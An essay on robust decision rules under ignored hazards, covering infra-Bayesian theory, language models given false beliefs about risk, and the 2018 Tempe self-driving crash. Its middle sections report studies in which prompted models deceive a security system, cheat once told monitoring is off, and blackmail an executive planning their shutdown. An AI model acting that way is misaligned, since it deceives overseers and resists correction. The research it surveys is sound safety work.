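*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines a hypothesis as a rule that assigns each action a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe next. In each round, nature picks any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The hypothesis is true if nature always stays within the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once. In one of the paper's examples, fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of a household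 robot's movements and the objects it handles, but the robot can describe people only by a set of distributions, partly because they may react to what it did earlier.

The agent values an action under a hypothesis by its lower expectation, the smallest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for the imagined opponent who picks that distribution. Within one hypothesis, this is the maxmin rule. But an infra-Bayesian agent usually has a prior over many hypotheses, so it takes the worst case within each and then averages across them.

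The drone has two hypotheses about the highway. The zero hypothesis sets the probability of the hazard to 0, while the open hypothesis allows any probability from 0 to 1. Staying on the pad has a value of 0 under both.

| Hypotheses the drone uses | Value of the highway | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero only | 1 | highway |
| Open only | −99 | pad |
| Open with weight *w*, zero with the rest | 1 − 100*w* | pad, if *w* is above 0.01 |
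| Both, without weights | −99 | pad |

The third row uses the contamination formula with *w* in place of ε. The last row is a Knightian mixture, a term Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nobody can express it in probabilities. The mixture combines the two sets and takes the worst member of the combined set. Here the combined set is the same as the open hypothesis, which already allows a probability of zero.

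Absolute continuity doesn't restrict the open hypothesis, because the designers specify it directly instead of building it around the zero hypothesis. But they have to let it include high enough probabilities to keep the drone off the highway. If the hypothesis allows only probabilities up to 0.1, the highway's worst value is −9, and the hypothesis needs a weight above 0.1 to prevent the landing. If it allows only probabilities up to 0.005, the drone lands on the highway at any weight.

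### Carrying forward the value of excluded branches

Epstein and Schneider add models to keep a maxmin agent's plans consistent over time. Diffractor and Vanessa instead attach two numbers to each distribution in the set. The result is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ over complete histories, a scale λ and an offset *b*. It values a payoff *f* at

λE_μ[*f*] + *b*,

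where E_μ is the expectation under μ. The lower expectation is now the smallest of these values in the set.

Every scale starts at 1 and every offset at 0. When the agent observes something, it discards the histories that the observation excludes and multiplies the scale by the probability that μ gave to the observation. It then adds to the offset what its plan would have earned on the discarded histories, weighted by their probability and the old scale.

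In Diffractor and Vanessa's example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments. In COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments. It plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails, because this earns more in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS.

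Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 0.5 in both environments, so both scales become 0.5. On tails, the plan would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25.

| The agent says | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation | If the agent ignores tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
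| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The lower expectations are the values the agent would have computed for the two complete plans before it saw the coin, so it has no reason to change its mind. If it ignored the tails branch, it would be indifferent, as the last column shows. A final step rescales the values so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1. Here, that means subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5, so "heads" is worth 0 and "tails" is worth 0.5.

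If every hypothesis contains a single distribution and the agent combines the hypotheses using weights, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. An agent whose hypotheses all assign the hazard zero probability is therefore in the same position as a Bayesian with a zero prior on it.

The open hypothesis helps the drone stay cautious after a long period without traffic. Suppose the drone watches the highway from its pad for 90 days and sees no traffic. Such a record counted heavily against the earlier warning model, but it doesn't count against the open hypothesis, which allows Murphy to keep the road clear for 90 days and then strike. Both hypotheses fit the record perfectly, and for a single landing the highway is still better than the pad only if *w* is below 0.01.

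### Performance against the best true guarantee

Appel and Kosoy judge a learning agent against what its hypotheses guarantee. A hypothesis guarantees the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. The agent's regret over *T* rounds is *T* times this guarantee, minus its expected total reward in the least favourable environment that the hypothesis allows. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis on its list earns, on average, at least about as much as the true hypothesis with the highest guarantee.

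The algorithm has two parts. One forecasts the outcome of each action, and the other chooses actions that either bring high reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. The forecasting part works like a betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the forecasts fall outside what that hypothesis allows. A separate pessimistic bettor profits whenever the agent receives less reward than forecast. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the forecasts can't stay badly wrong or badly optimistic.

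In the problems that Appel and Kosoy analyse in detail, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For robust Markov decision processes, they bound regret, up to logarithmic factors, by

*H*√(*S*³*AT*),

where *H*, *S* and *A* are again the numbers of steps per episode, states and actions, and *T* is the number of episodes. Unlike most work on these processes, their agent learns from the environment that Murphy controls and doesn't need an accurate simulator.

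This guarantee can require the drone to take risks. Suppose it can't see the highway from its pad. If the highway is always clear, both of its hypotheses are true. The open hypothesis guarantees 0 per round and the zero hypothesis guarantees 1, so an agent with low regret must earn nearly 1 per round, which means landing on the highway nearly every time. If the true hazard is 0.05, only the open hypothesis is true, and the drone could keep its regret low by staying on the pad. But until the first accident, the drone's records are the same in both worlds, so it can't land in one and stay on the pad in the other.

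Appel and Kosoy use rewards from 0 to 1, so an accident becomes 0, the pad 0.99 and a clear landing 1. Suppose a drone's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, the square root of a million. If the highway is clear, each round on the pad adds 0.01 to regret, so on average the drone uses the pad at most 100,000 times and lands on the highway at least 900,000 times. In the world where the hazard is 0.05, the same drone has at least a 90% chance of an accident. The guarantee still holds there, because an accident loses 0.99 in reward compared with the pad, and a regret limit of 1,000 allows about a thousand accidents.

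### Longer plans, less caution

The same thing happens to an agent that simply maximises its prior-weighted score over many rounds. Let the drone consider landing on the highway until the first accident and staying on its pad from then on. Over *T* rounds, this plan earns *T* under the zero hypothesis. Under the open one, the worst case is an accident on the first landing, which gives −99. The plan's score is

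(1 − *w*)*T* − 99*w*,

and the drone stays on its pad only if the open hypothesis has a weight above *T*/(*T* + 99).

| Rounds in the plan | Weight the open hypothesis needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

If the future is long enough, the drone will risk one accident to find out whether the highway is clear, even if it mostly believes the hypothesis that allows the hazard. A Knightian mixture avoids this because it gives the zero hypothesis no separate weight, so the plan scores −99 over any number of rounds and the drone stays at home. But if the highway is clear, the drone never learns that it is.

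### Testing the idea on slot machines

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent as a proof of concept. It stores only the corners of its set of affine measures, since only these can determine a lower expectation, so it can update a finite list. They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predicted choices, and on two-armed bandits, in which it repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Only the bandit tests bear on hazards.

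In one two-armed bandit test, each arm pays 1 or 0. The chance of a payout is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. These chances can change every round for any reason. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it misses out on 0.3 per pull, when the first arm is at 0.7 and the second at 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one particular pair of chances. One that is wrongly certain the first arm is better can miss out on 0.5 per pull. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, so the gap comes from the priors they chose.

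The other test includes a catastrophe. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm pays better but assigns no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. All the agents in the table choose whichever arm looks best at the time, without deliberate exploration.

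| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once in the median run of the mostly risky setting, while the misinformed Bayesian pulled it about 63 times. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

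Its caution also lowers its average reward in the mostly safe setting. It gives up about 40 in nearly every run, while an agent that always pulled the higher-reward arm would lose 960 in one run out of a hundred, an average of 9.6 per run. For agents that stick to one arm, avoiding the higher-reward arm is worthwhile when more than about 4% of worlds are risky. The misinformed Bayesian's prior of 1% is below this threshold and the true share is far above it, which is the same error as in the running decision.

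The test shows that when an agent's probability for the risky world would be badly wrong, the agent can do well without one. It doesn't show that the agent can cope with a hazard missing from its hypotheses, because Aryal and colleagues included the −1,000 outcome in them. The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its bandit problems have no states that an action could change.

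### Can an agent compute any of this?

Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds but give no efficient algorithm, and they leave open whether one exists for robust Markov decision processes. According to the 2023 post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the best policy for a prior over hypotheses is usually intractable too, as it is for ordinary Bayesian agents. A commenter defending the theory replies that it is natural to expect a prior that is both rich and tractable, and points to deep learning, in which simple algorithms do well across many domains. That is a reason to look for such a prior, but nobody has yet found one with the guarantees the theory needs.

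Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes an algorithm that computes the best policy when the states are fully visible and the task has a fixed length. It also shows how an agent can merge detailed states into coarser ones, leave the details unspecified, and keep a performance guarantee for the full problem.

### How much the hypotheses must explain

*Performance guarantees* uses an example to show what partial hypotheses add. An agent receives a bad observation in every round whose number isn't divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, and a good one in all other rounds. A classical agent that considers only environments with finitely many states gives this sequence almost no probability, so it can have low regret under all its hypotheses and still take a harmful action whenever it sees the sequence.

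Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has the hypothesis that rounds divisible by 4 or 9 are good, with the rest left open. Murphy could then show bad observations in two thirds of rounds, while the sequence shows them in about 61%. That difference is small if the sequence makes the agent take a costly action every time. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis must therefore avoid the costly action, even though none of its hypotheses describes the sequence exactly.

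The post also finds a weakness in the same argument. If events go much better than any true hypothesis guarantees, the agent can waste the difference and still meet its guarantee. In the post's example, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand finds a coin in its pocket that no hypothesis explains, and touches the stove. In the running decision, a drone that relied on the open hypothesis and earned an unexplained 4 per round could land on the highway every time, lose 4 per landing on average, and still meet its guarantee of 0. The post concludes that the agent probably needs very detailed hypotheses that explain most of its good luck as well as its bad luck.

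According to the reply beneath the post, a sensible learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, and people discovered chemistry through this kind of exploration. A stricter standard, also considered in the discussion, requires the agent to converge on the best policy for the true hypothesis. This standard fails when two true hypotheses have different best actions, as the zero and open hypotheses do when the highway is clear.

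### Pessimism and irreversible harm

Critics also commonly object that an agent that expects the worst of everything it can't predict will never do anything. Proponents answer that the agent considers the worst case only within each hypothesis. Some hypotheses can cap the chance of, say, a sudden stroke at a low value, and the agent can learn that they are true. A hypothesis under which every action ends in the same disaster also doesn't affect the choice, because it lowers every action's score equally.

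That answer deals with paralysis, but it can also remove the caution the designers want. If the open hypothesis lets the hazard strike on the pad as well, the harm cancels out, as it did under total variation, and the drone lands on the highway at every weight below 1. The designers' hypothesis has to leave open what happens on the highway but specify that the pad is safe.

Irreversible harm is harder for the theory to handle. *Performance guarantees* calls an action with permanent consequences a trap. In its example, one first move leads to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell, and the two possible environments swap which move leads where. No policy has low regret in both environments. The post notes that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve this problem, which classical learning theory hasn't solved either.

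The drone faces a trap if an accident makes every later round worth −99 too. The open hypothesis then needs a weight of only 0.01 to keep the drone on its pad, however long the plan is, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. So an agent that maximises its prior-weighted score can still be careful about permanent harm. But the regret bounds no longer help, because the drone falls short of the zero hypothesis's guarantee in every round if it never lands, and may fall short of the open hypothesis's guarantee forever if it lands once.

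A hypothesis can leave open only what the agent can represent. If the drone observes only "delivered" or "not delivered", even a hypothesis of complete ignorance allows nothing worse than a failed delivery. Designers can fix this without adding traffic to the model, because Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses can leave the reward open as well as the next state. The drone could have a single "landed" state and a hypothesis that allows any reward between −99 and 1 there. It would then be cautious about landing without representing what could go wrong, but it would refuse to land on the doorstep as well as the highway unless the designers gave it a way to tell them apart.

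## Language models given false beliefs about risk

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, so designers can't write down its hypotheses as they can for an infra-Bayesian agent. They can still influence what it believes about a risk by stating the risk in its prompt (the text it reads before it answers) or by training it further on documents that describe the risk.

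In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) told language models in prompts that the chance of detection after a deception was low, high or in between. They then compared the models' choices with a theory of how an agent with such limited beliefs should behave.

### An agent with a limited range of beliefs

The agent in the theory chooses repeatedly between honesty and deception. Honesty always yields *H*. Deception yields more, *S*, if it goes undetected and less, *F*, if it is detected. Here the hazard is detection, which harms the agent rather than a bystander. The agent knows all three payoffs but not the chance of detection, and it can consider only probabilities within a fixed interval.

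If the agent believes that the chance of detection is *b*, it values deception at (1 − *b*)*S* + *bF*. Setting this equal to *H* gives the critical probability

(*S* − *H*) / (*S* − *F*).

With the payoffs of the running decision, this is 1/100, the familiar 0.01.

An honest agent sees no evidence about detection, so every belief in its interval remains as plausible as before. An agent that deceives sees how often it is detected and, like Berk's Bayesian learner, settles on the belief closest to the truth in relative entropy, which here is the value in its interval nearest the true chance of detection. If it can consider only values from 0 to 0.1 and the true chance is 0.8, it settles on 0.1.

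Xu and colleagues assume that the true chance is above the critical probability, so honesty is the better choice. They then ask which actions can persist, using a looser variant of the Berk-Nash equilibrium that also covers actions an agent keeps returning to. Which actions can persist depends on where the interval lies.

Only deception can persist if the whole interval is below the critical probability, and only honesty can persist if it is all above. For example, a drone that can only consider hazards from 0 to 0.005 never values the highway below 0.5, however many accidents it has. If the interval contains the critical probability, honesty can persist because an honest agent never tests its beliefs, but the theorem doesn't rule out deception either.

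The true chance of detection doesn't affect this classification as long as it stays above the critical probability, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 wouldn't deter the overconfident agent. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the agent's prior beliefs than on the size of real penalties, although a heavier penalty that the agent knew about would lower the critical probability and could move it below the top of the interval.

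The mixed case is less worrying than it sounds if the agent remembers everything. Suppose its interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6, the critical probability is 0.45 and the true chance is 0.8. If the agent kept deceiving, its estimate would rise to 0.6, above the critical probability, and it would stop deceiving. It would then see no evidence that could make it more optimistic. An ordinary Bayesian learner would therefore deceive only a limited number of times. The theorem lists every action that could persist under some belief consistent with the evidence, including some that a particular learner would not settle on.

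### Fifty rounds against a security system

In the experiment, a language model could either exploit a security system or report honestly. The rewards, which were only numbers in the prompt, were 10 for reporting, 100 for exploiting the system undetected, and −100 for exploiting it and being detected. The critical probability of detection is therefore 90/200, or 0.45.

Xu and colleagues wrote three system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before everything else. The overconfident prompt put the risk of detection below 10%, and the pessimistic one put it above 90%. The third told the model to use the detection rate it had observed, but to raise any rate below 10% to 10% and lower any rate above 60% to 60%.

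The researchers tested eleven true risk levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran each combination of prompt and risk ten times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and before every choice the model saw the results of the previous ten rounds. They did this with models from six families, for a total of 1,980 runs: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. To measure where each run had settled, they counted how often the model exploited the system in the last 20 rounds.

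With the overconfident prompt, the models exploited the system nearly every time, even when detection was certain. A model that does this for 50 rounds under certain detection loses 5,000, while one that reports every time gains 500. With the pessimistic prompt, the models almost never exploited the system, even when detection was impossible and they were giving up 90 per round. With the mixed prompt, they deceived at intermediate rates that fell as the true risk rose but often stayed above zero even when the risk was well above 0.45.

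The short record may explain part of that last result. Suppose a model follows the mixed prompt exactly, detection is certain, and the model tries an exploit whenever it has no evidence. After one detection, it stays honest for ten rounds, then tries again once the detection drops out of the record. It would deceive in one round out of eleven, about 9% of the time, because it loses the evidence, not because its interval is too wide.

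### Did the prompts change beliefs?

The overconfident prompt also described the model as a "Red Team hacker" that would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt described it as a cautious security researcher and added, "Safety is your highest priority." A model could obey these instructions without forming any belief about the risk. In the theory, the overconfident agent learns from detections as far as its interval allows. The model in the experiment was instructed to learn very little, so obedience would also explain its persistence after repeated failures.

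Changing the payoffs would help separate the two explanations, just as varying the loss shows what probability an agent gives the hazard. An agent that puts the risk at 10% stops deceiving once the penalty passes 800, and one that puts it at 5% stops once the penalty passes 1,700. A model only playing a hacker might keep deceiving at any penalty. An agent that puts the risk at 90% starts deceiving once the reward for success passes 1,000, while a model told to put safety first might not. Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed, so their results fit both explanations.

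Xu and colleagues ran another experiment with a more neutral prompt, in which a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or to correct the user. Each choice had its own fixed chance of earning a reward. Xu and colleagues suppose that models treat agreement and correction as opposite ends of one scale, so that a failure of one counts as evidence for the other. Their theory therefore predicts that models will switch endlessly when both choices usually fail, and the models did switch most often in that case. But a model that changes its answer after each failure would do the same, without any false belief about how the rewards work.

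### A worst-case rule with the same beliefs

All three conditions changed what the model was told about the risk but not the rule for turning a risk estimate into a choice, which in the theory is always expected utility. The results therefore don't show whether a pessimistic rule would have protected an agent with a false belief, but one can work out from the payoffs what the maxmin rule would do.

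Deception is worth 100 − 200*b* if the chance of detection is *b*, so its value is always lowest at the upper end of the interval.

| Beliefs the agent allows | Value of deceiving, from lower to upper end | Maxmin choice | What the prompted models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100 to 80 | deceive | deceived nearly always |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 80 to −20 | be honest | deceived at intermediate rates |
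| 0.9 to 1 | −80 to −100 | be honest | almost never deceived |

The maxmin rule changes the choice only in the middle row. An expected-utility agent that spread its belief evenly over that interval would put the risk at 0.35, value deception at 30 and deceive. A maxmin agent values deception at −20 and takes the certain 10 for honesty. It then learns nothing about detection, so it stays honest even if nobody is watching.

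In the first row, even the worst belief the agent allows makes deception worth 80, eight times as much as honesty. Experience doesn't help, since it can move the agent's belief only as far as 0.1. The designers would need a rule that includes probabilities outside the interval. A total variation ball around each belief would make the agent honest only if its radius exceeded 0.35. With a relative-entropy penalty, the agent becomes honest when θ is below about 52, but only because 0.1 is a substantial probability. If the agent allowed only zero, it would deceive at every θ.

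Xu and colleagues propose changing the agent's beliefs instead, so that it can't represent a risk low enough to justify the unsafe action. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessment module whose output can never fall below a set floor. They also suggest adding more examples of failure to the training data, or disabling the part of the network that represents a low risk once researchers can find it.

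A probability floor would work for a known hazard in a known decision, but a designer who could set that floor could also set the correct probability. As a general safeguard, the floor must be higher than the critical probability of every decision the agent faces. The critical probability depends on the payoffs. It is 0.01 in the running decision and 0.45 in the security game, where it would be 0.9 if success were worth 1,000. An agent that put the chance of failure above 0.9 for every risky action would rarely act.

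### Acting on a statement without believing it

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that help distinguish belief from obedience. The tests measure whether a model uses a fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether the model defends the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for facts it learned in ordinary training.

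Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of making a model believe a false claim. One was a persuasive system prompt, chosen as the best of twenty. Another was editing the parts of the network that link particular concepts, which worked badly. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. Another language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the researchers train the first model on them. For each claim, they used 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing the claim up. They tested 24 claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B.

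Both prompting and fine-tuning affected what the model did. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would write the higher temperature into the code for a smart oven. But in debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of it.

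This suggests that the overconfident models in the security game may have persisted because they were following instructions. A prompt alone made them keep exploiting the system after ten detections in a row, whereas models in the other study tended to abandon prompted beliefs under pressure. The models in the security game were instructed not to update, which is an obvious reason for the difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because an opponent's argument and a run of bad results are different kinds of pressure.

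Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured obedience more directly by putting a false fact in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model often went along with the fact but nearly always said that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it used the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. If a user then told the model twice that it was wrong, it held to the fact in fewer than 1% of conversations.

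They also used a method that translates the network's intermediate activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often after the model had read a false claim than after a true one. However, Slocum and colleagues had found that simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones usually labeled even prompted falsehoods as true. The two studies used different models and kinds of prompt, so this internal evidence doesn't yet settle what a prompted model believes.

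### How deeply trained beliefs go

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the small model to treat any text between two special markers in its prompt as true. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the model trained with 10,000 facts used a new fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time. In a separate test, a model trained this way maintained the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, and the internal signs of falsity almost disappeared.

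A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, also learned to act on the facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Judged by its actions alone, it would have seemed to believe the facts firmly. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the small model for not citing the prompt, but they acknowledge that this may have taught it not to mention the source without deepening its belief.

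Slocum and colleagues also found that models held plausible falsehoods, such as false news and subtle technical errors, more firmly than those that contradicted basic knowledge. One model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In the strictest test of internal activity, classifiers detected most implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it.

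If the same holds for hazards, ordinary false beliefs will be the hardest to correct. "The city closed this highway to traffic in March" is plausible, concerns a recent event and contradicts none of the drone's other beliefs. "Cars can't damage pizza boxes" should be much easier to correct, although both beliefs make the landing look harmless.

Contradictions don't reliably prompt a model to correct itself. Slocum and colleagues told a reasoning model to look for conflicts with other facts and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), which made almost no difference. The model sometimes recalled that 350°F was the usual advice for baking a cake and still chose 450°F. After settling on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer.

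Fine-tuning can also change more than the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave an average probability of under 1%, while models fine-tuned on a single false fact gave 34%. A model trained to believe that a road is empty might become less cautious partly because it has become more credulous generally. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that researchers can't assume the training worked, since a fine-tuned model may be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts.

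### Implanted beliefs about danger

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, implanted a belief about the same hazard as in the security game to test whether a model that hides a harmful goal under observation would reveal it once it thought nobody was watching. They first stated in the prompt that monitoring was off, then fine-tuned the models on documents that made the statement credible. For most of the tests, they had to instruct the models to have a hidden goal.

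Before the fine-tuning, models often suspected that the statement was part of a test. In one set of coding tasks, the model seemed to believe the statement in 48% of its responses and cheated in 16%. After the fine-tuning, those figures rose to 84% and 58%. The model never cheated, before or after, when its reasoning showed doubt. So telling a model that a danger is absent had less effect on its behaviour than convincing it.

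The change in belief explains only part of the increase in cheating. Before the fine-tuning, the model cheated in a third of the responses in which it believed the statement. If that share had stayed the same, cheating would have risen only to about 28%. But the share doubled to two thirds, perhaps because the model was now more confident that nobody was watching, or because the training had made it more willing to cheat. In these tasks, the model never cheated when it knew monitoring was on, which is evidence against a general increase in its willingness to cheat. In another set of tasks, however, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. Haroen and colleagues found that the fine-tuning often damaged the models' reasoning, and they added a further training step to limit this.

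Sutradhar and Roger tested the effect of telling a model that a simulated system was real, the opposite of the mistake made by agents that have taken real systems for simulated ones. In their scenario, a model runs a company's email and can blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. Their specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 11% of conversations. When they added a statement that the mailbox was a live corporate account, the rate was 7%, 11% or 17%, depending on where in the prompt they put it. They don't regard this as a clear effect.

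The model had rarely called the scenario a test, so the statement may have added no new information. An instruction had a larger effect. In another batch of runs, giving the model the goal of putting practical results ahead of ethical concerns raised the rate from 11 of 60 conversations to 23. When Sutradhar and Roger presented the same goal as a fact about the model, the count was 14.

### Telling a model to assume the worst

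The natural way to give a language model a robust rule is to tell it to assume the worst, but none of the experiments described here tested that instruction on a model that believed a danger was absent. The pessimistic prompt in the security game included an instruction to put safety first, but it also put the risk above 90%, which alone would have been enough to make an expected-utility agent honest. Combining the safety-first instruction with the estimate of under 10% would show how much the instruction achieves without a belief that the risk is high.

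Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing a robust rule. They told fine-tuned models that their recent training had included something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. Like a robust rule, this instruction directed the models to distrust what they had learned without identifying the error. It lowered their belief in the implanted facts only slightly, so the drone would probably still report that the highway was closed.

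But the test measured what the models said was true. A model might keep the false belief and still decline the risky action, just as a person who is sure that a gun is unloaded can still refuse to point it at anyone.

If it did decline, the designers would want to know why. A model that took "assume the worst" to mean the worst value in its interval would still deceive in the first row of the table, where that value is 0.1. A model that became honest must have either considered a risk above 0.45 or treated the instruction as an order to be careful. Such an order is easy to give, but its effect may be as shallow as the prompted beliefs that models abandoned in debate. A user who argued patiently that the highway was closed might talk the drone out of its caution.

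A language model that rates a hazard at zero has one advantage over the formal agents, because its reasoning isn't confined to a fixed support. A model that believes the highway is closed can still describe a car driving round the barrier, and an instruction to consider the worst might lead it to do so. But it can just as easily describe the doorstep collapsing, so the designers again face the problem of imaginary catastrophes, now without a radius or a θ to limit it.

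The same ability might help when the model's plan omits the hazard altogether. A language model that planned the delivery without considering traffic probably learned a good deal about traffic in training, and asking it what could go wrong may be enough to make it consider traffic. If nothing in its training described the hazard, asking wouldn't help, and the model would consider some other risk and then make the landing.

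## Deployed systems whose models left out a hazard

Real systems have made mistakes like the drone's. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian whose path its software never predicted correctly. In 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations' computers during security tests, often after describing those computers as part of a simulation. Nobody has reported that the car or the agents used a robust decision rule, so any account of what such a rule would have changed is analysis that goes beyond the investigators' findings.

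### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car had been approaching at about 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which drew on the car's records, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

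| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
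| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along that lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane.

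The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not consider jaywalkers.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's braking rules then prevented it from responding. The rules capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. If preventing a collision required exceeding these limits, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator during that second. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

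After the delay, the software was allowed to brake up to the cap only if that would still prevent the collision. Braking that hard would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards where she had put her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

An earlier prediction would have given the car enough time to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. To stop in that distance, it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact.

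### What a robust rule would have done for the car

The car's model could represent an object in the car's path, so it included the hazard as a possible outcome. But until 1.5 seconds before impact, it in effect gave a collision with Herzberg a probability of zero, because every path it recorded for her kept her out of the car's way.

Uber's engineers knew the software had limitations, and they relied on the operator to deal with them. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk from these limitations. Streetsblog USA reported that people had crossed that stretch of road on foot before.

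A relative-entropy penalty would have made no difference while the software assigned the collision zero probability. If the software had assigned a crossing even a small probability, the penalty could have made the car slow down, because a death is an enormous loss.

Contamination, which reserves some probability for the worst outcome, would have made the car slow down for Herzberg even if the system did not predict that she would cross. If the reserve were the same for every object, however, the car would also have slowed for parked cars and signposts, the kind of false alarm Uber wanted to avoid. The engineers could have limited this by reserving more probability for objects whose classification kept changing. The system reclassified Herzberg several times within about four seconds, which it probably would not have done with a signpost.

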